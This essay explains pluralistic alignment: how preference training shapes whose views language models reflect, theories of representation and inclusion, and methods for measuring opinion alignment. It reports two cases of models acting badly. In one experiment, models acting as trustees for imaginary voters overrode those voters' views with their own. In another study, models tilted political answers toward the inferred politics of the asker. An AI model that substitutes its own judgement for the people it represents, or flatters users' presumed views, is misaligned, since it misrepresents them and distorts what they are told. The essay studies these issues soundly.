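# Whose viewpoints AI models represent: pluralistic alignment and personalisation

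## From people's judgements to a model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that generates text; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of existing writing, then adjust its behaviour, largely using people's judgements about which responses are better. People disagree in these judgements, and on matters such as what is offensive or how much room a city should give to cars, often nobody is mistaken. Pluralistic alignment is the effort to tune and test models in ways that preserve this disagreement instead of averaging it out. A related field, personalisation, adapts a model's responses to one user. Both affect whose viewpoints a model's behaviour reflects.

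### Text, comparisons and scores

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training data for Claude Opus 5, released that July, at more than ten trillion tokens. They come from crawled websites, licensed collections, printed works and the output of other models, in languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the people behind the web portion "data subjects" and notes that many of them contribute without consent or even awareness. The model therefore picks up opinions during pre-training, in proportions that probably depend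 more on who writes online than on how many people hold each opinion.

After pre-training, a model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. This further training is called post-training. It usually begins with examples of requests and good answers, which teach the model the question-and-answer format, and then moves on to training on preferences.

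To collect preference data, a developer shows an annotator, usually a paid worker, a prompt with two responses and records which one the annotator thinks is better. Annotators often answer on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while some early work at Anthropic used eight points, which rules out ties. Most developers then keep only which response won, so the record is the same whether the annotator found the other response appalling or only slightly worse. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, but dropped this for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The winning response may also be wrong, because the annotator may have had to choose the less bad of two wrong responses.

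Annotators also work from instructions. Developers mostly buy preference data from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes the two sides agreeing on detailed documents that cover priorities and corner cases before the work begins. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often decides which values come first. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. Preference data therefore mix the annotator's views with the client's, and nobody has a good way to measure the proportions.

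The next step turns the comparisons into something a computer can optimise. A reward model is a second model, typically a language model that developers have modified to output a single number, and its job is to score responses. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

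which is the logistic function of the difference s(A) − s(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible; for each recorded choice, it minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to that choice.

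The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy and not as a measuring instrument. The labels may come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks, and that choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. The formula also has no term for who made each judgement. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 70 are certain that A is better while 30 are certain that B is. The best-fitting gap in scores is about 0.85, the same as if all 100 were unsure and each picked A seven times in ten. A pooled reward model, which a developer fits to everyone's comparisons together, cannot distinguish these two situations.

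Finally, the developer tunes the language model on the scores. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score is only a proxy for people's judgements, and optimising too hard for it degrades the model, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, but the logic is much the same. Lambert thinks RLHF mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, such as warmth, tone and how much to say.

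RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. A newer method rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, so people's opinions affect only the choice of problems. A program cannot check answers to a question about immigration or abortion in this way, so the scores have to come from somebody's judgement or a substitute for it.

### Users and written principles

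Users of the finished product also supply data. They rate responses with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side to see which they pick. According to Lambert, whether a company trains on these choices or only uses them to compare models depends on the application. Anthropic says it may train on chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise permits it. It may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models, though its employees are not a representative sample of the public.

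An assistant with stored memories keeps notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations with that user. This changes the user's experience but not the model that everyone shares. Ziems and colleagues grant that such features give users some agency, but find that most users have little control or influence over how developers design these systems.

Developers have found ways to use fewer human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down a set of principles (the constitution). A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a principle, and the developer trains on the revised versions. Then a model picks the response that fits the principles better from each pair, and these picks replace annotators' choices in the preference data. A later variant uses rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt, often written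 by a language model. Developers use these methods partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and calls it the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as its authors. The company also sought comments from outside experts.

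This moves choices from annotators to the people who write the principles, though how far is hard to say. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Lambert reports that the leading companies regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI feedback in their latest models. He describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. A bias in one judging model recurs in every comparison it labels. However, annotators already had less freedom than the phrase "human feedback" suggests, because they were working to a client's instructions. Anyone can also read a published constitution, even if they can't change it, whereas labelling instructions mostly stay private.

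### Three forms of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways for a model to handle disagreement that its developer wants to preserve, and most later work uses its vocabulary. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model shows the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping car access as it is. Which views it includes depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence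 for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, a survey by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), instead defines a reasonable answer as an interpretation or solution that the majority would agree upon. Taken literally, that definition excludes every minority view, though the method is meant to show several views. A definition that is too broad creates false balance, where a fringe claim appears on equal terms with a well-supported one.

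Steerable pluralism is the ability to follow a stated perspective. A model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility should reason about car-free streets consistently from that priority. Its answer has to be faithful to the perspective, not just change with the instruction, because a model can react strongly to a group's name and still produce a stereotype of the group. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger of stereotyping, and also that somebody must decide which perspectives a model may adopt.

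Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers should split in the same proportions over many repetitions. Formally, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x), meaning that the model M gives answer y to question x about as often as the group G does. A view held by one resident in a hundred would appear in about one answer in a hundred, which is accurate but may be of little use to that resident. The group G is the reference population, whose judgements are the standard for assessing the model. For a product with users all over the world, it is far from obvious who should be in that group.

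The choice matters even within one city. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the city as a whole.

Personalisation differs from all of these aims because it succeeds when a response suits one individual. A resident who cycles to work might get an answer about car-free streets that fits her circumstances and opinions perfectly, but this would not show whether the model can lay out the other positions, argue faithfully from somebody else's, or reproduce the spread of opinion in the city. Likewise, a model that matches the city's opinions exactly may serve this cyclist badly. The line between personalisation and steerable pluralism is blurred, because the techniques overlap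 and Sorensen and colleagues list customisation as an important use of steerability. But a steerable model is judged against a perspective that anybody can name and test, while a personalised model is judged against a particular person, whose views may not match any nameable perspective.

### Minority views and marginalised groups

"Minority" can mean two things in this field, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion. A minority view is a judgement that few people in the data share, whatever their position in society. A marginalised group is one with little social power, whatever its size and whatever its members think. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, study minorities in the first sense. For each text an annotator rated, they calculate the share of the other annotators who gave a different rating, then average these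 shares over the texts. The annotator's age, sex and origin do not affect the calculation.

People can hold a rare opinion without being marginalised, and the reverse is also true. A rich property developer who wants to open every pedestrian street in the city to traffic may be nearly alone in that opinion and still have influence with councillors. Wheelchair users might have little influence on the city's transport planning even though most of them want more car-free streets, as do 80 per cent of residents in the example above. A method that protects rare judgements would help the developer but not the wheelchair users, while a method that sorts people by group would not identify him.

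*The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of annotators in content moderation, found that models were furthest from a demographic group labelled SSA, even though it was the largest group in the pool, with 169 members. The proposed explanation is that pre-training text contains too little of this group's perspective on what is offensive, but this is still a hypothesis. Members of a group also disagree with each other. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, recommends recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts are about, but cautions that this does not settle who may legitimately speak for a community.

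Representation concerns whether a view reaches the model accurately and affects what it does, while inclusion concerns whether the person who holds the view can influence, contest or refuse that use. A wheelchair user's posts about kerbs and parking may be in the pre-training text without her knowledge. She may never be invited to compare responses, or she may compare hundreds under instructions that leave no room for what she thinks. Other raters may outvote her, or the point may already be settled in a constitution. At which steps can a viewpoint be lost, distorted or used without its holder having a say?

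## Being represented and being included

Whose viewpoints an AI model represents depends on what it takes to represent a person, which political theorists were debating long before language models existed. Most of the modern debate starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In Pitkin's shortest definition, to represent is to make present again, so a representative brings someone's voice into a place where that person is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that this definition leaves a lot open, including whose description of the voice counts and what the representative may do with it.

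### Pitkin's four kinds

Pitkin distinguished four senses of "representation". Formalistic representation concerns the arrangements that authorise representatives and hold them accountable. A city councillor is authorised because residents elected her and accountable because they can vote her out, so in this sense she represents them however badly she does the job. Descriptive representation is resemblance, so a council represents a city better the more its members are like the residents in background, experience or interests. Symbolic representation, the kind a monarch provides, succeeds when people accept the symbol as standing for them. Substantive representation is what the councillor does on the residents' behalf, and they can judge it by whether the results serve their interests.

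Pitkin thought that people often quarrel about representation because they have different kinds in mind, and the same happens with language models. Distributional pluralism, under which a model's answers split in the same proportions as a population's, is a descriptive standard. A model could meet it and still give a wheelchair user useless advice about step-free routes, which is a failure of substantive representation. Another model, made without the involvement of any wheelchair user, might give her excellent advice. If a company publicises a diverse panel of advisers and then ignores their advice, the representation is symbolic at best. Formalistic representation is mostly missing, since nobody elects annotators or the people who write a model's constitution.

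Theorists disagree about how much it matters that representatives resemble the people they represent. Pitkin objected that resemblance leaves no room for accountability, since a person can be very like me without owing me anything. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, thinks its value depends on circumstances. Mansbridge argues that a disadvantaged group needs representatives from its own ranks when, for example, its members mistrust outsiders or nobody has yet fully articulated its interests. The second case applies quite directly to annotation. Developers who already know what wheelchair users need from an assistant can write it into the instructions. Otherwise, they probably won't think of the right questions either, and will need people who would.

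### Samples and spokespeople

Descriptive representation differs from a statistician's representative sample in that nobody in a sample acts for anybody else. Suppose the city polls 1,000 residents at random about car-free streets. If half of all residents want more of them, 19 polls in 20 will find support between about 47 and 53 per cent. The sample will also contain roughly ten members of any group that makes up one per cent of the city, too few to measure the group's views well, because the margin of error is some thirty points either way. The pollster can solve that by interviewing more members of the group, but the respondents still won't be representatives. They spoke for themselves, nobody authorised them to speak for others, and a resident who dislikes the result cannot hold them to account.

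The spokesperson of a disability organisation is the opposite case. She may be older, better educated and more political than most of the members, which would make her a bad sample. But they chose her, she argues for them, and they can replace her.

People sampled from a population can also act on its behalf. Some theorists want to choose representatives by lottery, and in British Columbia a Citizens' Assembly of unelected lay people was asked to assess and design the province's electoral system on behalf of everyone else. Its members knew they were acting for other people, whereas annotators who pick the better of two responses usually haven't agreed to do that.

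The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, calls people "conscripted" representatives when an audience takes them to speak for a group without their knowledge or against their will. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation, which requires somebody to grant the power consciously. If a developer files one annotator's ratings under "disabled users", she becomes the spokesperson for a very large group, though neither she nor the group agreed to it. Saward's *The representative claim* goes further and puts claim-making at the core of representation. Somebody claims to stand for a group, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. A company that advertises its model as reflecting the values of the world's peoples makes such a claim. The audience that accepts it may well be customers and regulators, while the people it describes never hear of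 it.

### Delegates and trustees

A representative who knows what people want still has to decide whether to do it. A delegate does what they have asked for, while a trustee does what she judges best. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would act as a trustee, arguing that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to his voters' opinion betrays them.

Pitkin held that both sides are partly right. A representative must act in people's interests, but in a way that responds to their wishes, and cannot be persistently at odds with them. Pitkin also rejected the idea that representing somebody means imitating him. For example, a man who is bad with numbers might send a colleague to a financial conference in his place. Imitating him there would defeat the purpose, because he would panic at the numbers and probably decide wrongly.

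Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tried both roles on language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, to vote for them on policy proposals. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version it gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six successive five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores u₀ to u₅ as

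U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and recorded a vote for whichever option had the higher total. The discount factor α lies between 0 and 1. Near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and at 0 only the first five years count.

On questions where experts largely agree, the long-sighted trustee's answers moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent of the imaginary voters to nearly all of them. On contested questions, its answers moved towards the model's default answer, the one the model gave without a voter profile. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Agreement with the models' default answers on contested questions rose from 19 to almost 62 per cent among Republican profiles and fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent, among Democratic profiles.

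No real voters took part, so the experiment cannot show whether the delegate's predictions were right or which votes served anyone's interests. The evidence for the drift is stronger because it comes from comparing each model with itself. When acting as trustees for the Republican profiles, the models often replaced the voter's opinion with their own. Unlike an elected politician, a model that does this doesn't have to seek re-election.

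### What inclusion adds

The case for treating inclusion as separate from representation comes from a dispute about replacing research participants with language models. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals for doing so: thirteen papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Ten were broadly in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, and eight were meant to make data more diverse by simulating particular groups, including some that researchers have long excluded or exploited.

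Agnew and colleagues define representation much as Pitkin does, as understanding people's needs, interests and perspectives and "making present" the findings. Inclusion, for them, concerns participants' agency and exercise of power. They take this pairing from Sherry Arnstein, a theorist of public planning, for whom participation had to redistribute power to people who lacked it. A participant can withhold her data, resist a study, drop out, say that she is unhappy with it, or report it to a regulator or a journalist if it is unethical. If a model takes her place, she loses these powers to the developers, even if it reproduces her answers perfectly. Agnew and colleagues accept that some people might gladly give up the role, but think that somebody should ask them first.

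People can be invited into a discussion and still be excluded. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished two kinds of exclusion, as Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*. External exclusion keeps people out of the discussion. Internal exclusion lets them in, but unspoken expectations about how people should talk make what they say count for less. Young was thinking of citizens whose speech others dismissed as too emotional or too rhetorical. An annotation task can restrict what people say even more than a meeting does. If an annotator sees that both responses about dropped kerbs rest on the same mistake, but the form accepts only "A" or "B", she can't report it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving annotators an "unsure" option and space for open-ended comments. It also recommends telling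 them what their labels are for, because people judge differently when they think a judgement will lead to a punishment.

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young argues that treating everybody identically doesn't achieve inclusion. A process has to attend to the social relations that put people in different positions, from which they learn different things about their society. She also argues that a shared position doesn't produce a shared opinion. Members of a group disagree about politics, belong to other groups too, and may not think of the group as part of who they are. One wheelchair user on a panel therefore brings experience that the others lack, but she can't speak for wheelchair users in general, because they don't all share one view.

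### Four cases

Representation and inclusion can each occur without the other. Suppose a city has an assistant that answers questions about transport, and an organisation of wheelchair users helps decide what the developer will ask annotators, checks whether the assistant describes its members' concerns correctly, and can insist on changes or end the arrangement. Its members are both represented and included, but this takes time and money, and the developer has to give up some control.

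More often, a developer infers a view from data. The assistant has learned about kerbs and blocked pavements from what wheelchair users have posted online, and it explains the problems well. The people who wrote the posts are represented but not included. They may benefit a good deal, but they never agreed to be represented this way, and if their views change, the assistant will keep repeating the old ones until somebody retrains it. Agnew and colleagues give the example of social media users' worries about privacy, which shifted after March 2018 in a way that a model trained on earlier text would not have predicted.

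Suppose the developer does invite a wheelchair user to compare responses. She prefers the one that mentions access, but most of the other annotators prefer the shorter one, and the majority label goes into the training data. Whether she was included at all is debatable. Someone who loses a vote has still had a say if they had a real chance to persuade the others and could object to the procedure. Most annotators never meet the others and have no way to object. By Agnew and colleagues' standard, such an annotator was merely present, so real cases of inclusion without representation are probably rarer than they seem.

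Fleisig and colleagues describe how developers can misread an annotator's dissent by confusing two senses of "bias". An annotator whose ratings lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and developers may infer that she is prejudiced or careless. But she may know more about the subject than the other annotators, in which case the average needs correcting.

A resident who writes nothing online and speaks a language that none of the annotators know is neither represented nor included. But some people are missing from the data by choice. A person who refuses to let a developer use her posts has exercised the agency that inclusion is meant to protect, even though the data look the same as if others had left her out. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi similarly argues that staying away or keeping silent in politics can advance a group's interests.

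### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any method said to take account of people's views, two about representation and two about inclusion.

Researchers can check whether a system has captured a person's view accurately by comparing its predictions with her own judgements on cases it has not seen, and by asking her whether she recognises the reasons it attributes to her. Matching the group's average is not enough, because errors about individual members can cancel out.

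To test whether a view affects what the model does, one can remove the view from the data, or reverse it, and see what changes. In the earlier example of 70 annotators who prefer response A and 30 who prefer B, the 30 have no effect if the developer keeps only the majority label. In a pooled reward model, they limit the gap between the two scores, which would otherwise grow for as long as training continued. But A still scores higher, and the harder the developer optimises for the score, the less often the tuned model will produce B.

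Pitkin's formal question is whether the people who hold the view authorised this use of it, and Salkin's point is that authorising takes a conscious decision. A wheelchair user who accepted a forum's terms of service so she could complain about a bus stop did not, by accepting them, appoint anyone to speak for her.

Mansbridge says accountability can mean explaining what one has done or being open to punishment for it. A developer could tell annotators how it used their judgements and which ones it overrode, and many would probably value this. But they would still need some way to contest those decisions and make the developer change course, or to withdraw their judgements.

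Each of the four can be met in part, and meeting one is little evidence of meeting the others. The third is especially difficult for groups, because an organisation can authorise a use on behalf of its members, but hardly anyone can do so for all wheelchair users.

### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Some would drop the last two tests, arguing that if a system can predict a person's judgement on any question, it already has whatever she would have contributed, and asking her only takes up her time. The argument is stronger than it may sound. Fleisig and colleagues, who want more attention paid to minority annotators, warn that collecting these annotators' opinions can burden them without giving them much in return. Elected politicians also often represent people poorly.

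Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, consider projects that train a model on a voter's survey answers and let it stand in for her in a collective decision. They think it is not yet feasible, at the time of writing, to build proxies that reliably track a voter's judgements, but they grant the argument's main premise and suppose that the proxies work. In that case the proxies could follow voters' preferences more faithfully than politicians do. With a fair rule for combining the proxies' votes, a city might get some of the benefits of direct participation for no more effort than an election takes. They say the experiment is worth running.

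They still oppose it, because accuracy secures only some of what they value in democracy. They name six values: equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation (giving losers a reason to accept the result), transformation (changing one's mind through contact with others) and collective intelligence. A citizen who leaves politics to a proxy no longer participates in it herself. The proxy extrapolates from what she thought when she filled in the survey. Surveying her again from time to time would keep it up to date, but she would still never meet the people she disagrees with, and might never discover that a shopkeeper who opposes car-free streets is worried about deliveries and has nothing against wheelchairs. New proposals tend to come from people who are active in public life, and proxies working from existing preferences may not produce them.

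Lazar and Manuali's objection about conciliation seems weaker. They argue that people on the losing side have little reason to accept a verdict they can't inspect or reproduce. This is persuasive when a language model writes the compromise. But if each proxy casts a ballot and the city counts them, the rule is as plain as in any election. How each proxy arrived at its vote remains opaque, though a voter could check her own proxy's vote and overrule it. If she can, the system no longer relies on accurate prediction alone, because it gives her a way to contest the result.

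A perfect predictor of Pitkin's man at the financial conference would copy his panic along with his values. A system that corrected his mistakes would be acting as a trustee, and someone would have to decide what counts as a mistake. Predicting a person's choices accurately also doesn't give a system permission to make those choices, just as a bank that knew exactly how a customer would spend her savings would still have no right to spend them.

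How much inclusion matters depends on the stakes. Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, where procedures should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. They say that equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms. If an assistant is setting the length of one user's answers, accurately predicting her preference is probably enough, particularly if she can change the setting. Accurate prediction is much less clearly enough for deciding how an assistant describes a religious minority to everyone who asks about it.

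### When inclusion protects the system

Other critics doubt that inclusion is the remedy. *Terms of inclusion* (Hoffmann, 2020) argues that it can stabilise the arrangements that harmed people. After researchers and journalists exposed discrimination by data systems, the companies and governments behind those systems needed a way to admit the harm without giving up power, and inclusion gave them one. If the problem is that some people are missing from the data, the solution is to add them, and people stop discussing whether anyone should build the system. Hoffmann borrows the phrase "the terms of inclusion" from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed. It refers to the conditions that people have to accept when others include them.

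Hoffmann's most telling example is a face-recognition project for which low-wage workers secretly photographed homeless people and college students to make the training images more diverse. The images may well have become more statistically representative, but the people in them gained no obvious benefit from being easier for a machine to identify.

Arguably, this was never inclusion in Agnew and colleagues' sense, since nobody asked the people in the photographs and the project therefore fails the test of authorisation. Hoffmann criticises inclusion that happens without an upheaval in existing hierarchies of power. But the argument also applies when people do have a say. The wheelchair users' organisation might spend a year improving the assistant's answers about ramps, after which the city closes its staffed helpline and cites the collaboration whenever someone complains. The members would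 have influenced the answers but had no say in closing the helpline, the decision that affected them most.

Hoffmann's evidence is a deliberately selective reading of corporate, academic and industry materials, which Hoffmann calls provocative rather than complete. It shows that companies can use inclusion in this way, but not how often they do, or whether the people involved would have been better off refusing. Refusing also has a drawback, because the assistant keeps giving bad answers about ramps in the meantime. The critique does establish that the fourth test has to cover more than correcting one's own entry. People also need some power to object to a system's purpose, and Agnew and colleagues ask for something close to this when they say that participants should help to set the agenda.

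### Disagreement and relativism

A developer can let in more views without treating them all as equally right. The case for inclusion does not require moral relativism, roughly the doctrine that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a culture or a person. The claim that people ought to have a say in what affects them is a moral claim, and its defenders mean it to apply even to developers who disagree. Recording that 30 of 100 annotators found a post harmless also does not commit anyone to the view that it was harmless.

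Young's argument depends on a society being able to get things wrong. When one group's experience dominates, its blind spots affect everyone else, and hearing from people in other positions helps to correct them. Young calls the result "objective political judgement". For example, a planner who has never used a wheelchair may believe that a street is accessible, and a wheelchair user who has tried to cross it can show that it isn't.

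Developers also have to set limits on which labels and views are acceptable, and Fleisig and colleagues want them to do it openly. Annotators might reasonably label a picture "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and labels that require medical knowledge should come from people who have it. These limits are much harder to set for hate speech. Developers who leave them to a majority vote are still setting limits, but ones that nobody can easily identify or challenge. People can settle such limits fairly without agreeing on everything, just as citizens can live under common laws without doing so. Developers who give each user a personalised model also have to set limits, because they must decide whether the model should go along with misinformation that a user believes.

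## Measuring whose views a model expresses

Researchers usually measure whose views a model expresses by giving it an opinion survey that people have already answered. They ask it each multiple-choice question and work out how often it picks each answer. They then compute the distance between the model's answers and those of a population, averaged over many questions. A small distance means that the model resembles the population, and so represents it in Pitkin's descriptive sense.

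The simplest distance is total variation. If P(y) is the share of people who choose answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. Take the city whose residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over car-free streets, and a model that gives the same three answers 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The gaps are 20, 10 and 10 points, and half their sum is 20 points, or 0.2. That is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. A distance of 0 means that they are identical, and 1 means that they have no answer in common.

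Total variation counts all misplaced answers equally, even on a scale that runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Many researchers therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, which weights each misplaced answer by the number of steps it would have to move.

Two datasets from 2023 established the method of comparing a model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. OpinionQA uses Americans' answers to surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and GlobalOpinionQA extends the comparison to other countries. According to *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026), early studies with these datasets found that RLHF concentrates a model's answers on a few options.

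### What counts as the model's answer

Recent models can estimate public opinion fairly well. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of people would give each of four answers to 59 questions about the economy that Pew put to Americans in 2019. The models gave estimates for the whole population and for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were off by an average of 0.14 in total variation distance, compared with 0.27 for guessing 25 per cent for every answer.

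The same researchers also had smaller models answer as individual respondents, then counted the answers. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, had an error of 0.19 when it estimated percentages but 0.43 when it played the respondents, much worse than the even guess. The three post-trained models tested this way also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. Outsiders can't repeat the full comparison on the leading models because the companies that make them don't release the versions from before post-training.

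A model can describe opinions that its own answers don't reflect. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that three models stated for a country's answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters, which determine what a model picks. The two measures had different top answers on 37 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers, so a researcher who uses them will report better alignment, even though users may never see the answer that the model rated most common.

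Hedging also helps a model's score. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely an Olmo model's stated percentages matched their opinions, Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its percentages evenly will match them closely even if it has learned nothing about Mongolia.

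A model's answers can also change with who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far models' answers were from Democrats' on 30 of Pew's most partisan questions, using a Wasserstein distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For GPT-5, the distance was 0.17 with a plain prompt, 0.32 when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American filling in a survey, and 0.82 when the prompt suggested the asker was conservative. A plain prompt gives a usable baseline, since the differences among ordinary askers were small, but it is a poor guide to how a model will answer when the prompt hints at the asker's politics.

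### Which population to compare with

The verdict depends just as much on the reference population. When the model in the example from Wu and Bodhwani swaps the answers of two equal groups, the total variation distance for the whole city is 0. Within the first group, where people answer yes with probability 0.8 and the model with probability 0.2, it is

½ (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6

and it is the same within the second. The errors cancel because the population's distribution is only a weighted average of the groups' distributions, and very different groups can have the same average. The exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured could cancel in the same way. A model that makes Democrats too left-wing and Republicans too right-wing by equal amounts will still get the country about right.

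Measuring each group separately would catch this, but it may still miss the loss of a minority view within a group. Wu and Bodhwani describe a subgroup that divides 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, smaller than Claude's average on the Pew questions, even though the model leaves out an opinion held by one person in ten. They recommend checking separately whether a model keeps rare but credible answers.

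The views of small groups are hard to measure because a survey may include only ten or so of their members. Even if a model perfectly matches an evenly divided group on a yes-or-no question, its distance from the answers of ten sampled members will average about 0.12. An error of that size is therefore almost no evidence about how well the model represents the group.

Wu and Bodhwani also reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics that were public by mid-October 2026. Only 29 stated which form of pluralism they were after and also used real data on the opinions of an identifiable population. Some of these fit in more than one place, which gives 38 entries:

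| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range of reasonable views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a stated perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match the shares of opinion | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Subgroups have 14 entries overall, but none of the works in the table tests whether the range of views a model presents includes those that a particular subgroup, or even a particular country, finds reasonable. If most wheelchair users favoured an option for car-free streets that hardly anyone else in the city had thought of, no test in the table would reveal that a model had left it out. The empty cell in the second row matters less, because it depends largely on how the reviewers classified the works. The zeros also come from one search with strict criteria, which may have missed such a study.

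Existing tests of viewpoint coverage mostly lack data on which views different groups find defensible. Nie and colleagues, for instance, used 762 opinions from the debate website Kialo to test whether models can tell viewpoints apart, but their test doesn't record who holds each viewpoint. They found that models often overestimate how many distinct opinions a passage contains. Wu and Bodhwani propose collecting the missing data by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question.

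### Two tests of political slant

In 2026, two widely reported tests seemed to disagree about whether chatbots are politically biased. The Washington Post published the first, "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them.", on 24 June. The newspaper put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Arya, which the social network Gab promotes as conservative, did so in 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

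Chalmers University of Technology announced the second test in an October press release with a much more reassuring headline, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). According to the release, the study of the Swedish parliamentary election found no clear preference for any party. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. They combined every proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech, and worded each combination neutrally, positively and negatively. Six models received all 24,717 prompts in Swedish, making 148,302 attempted texts.

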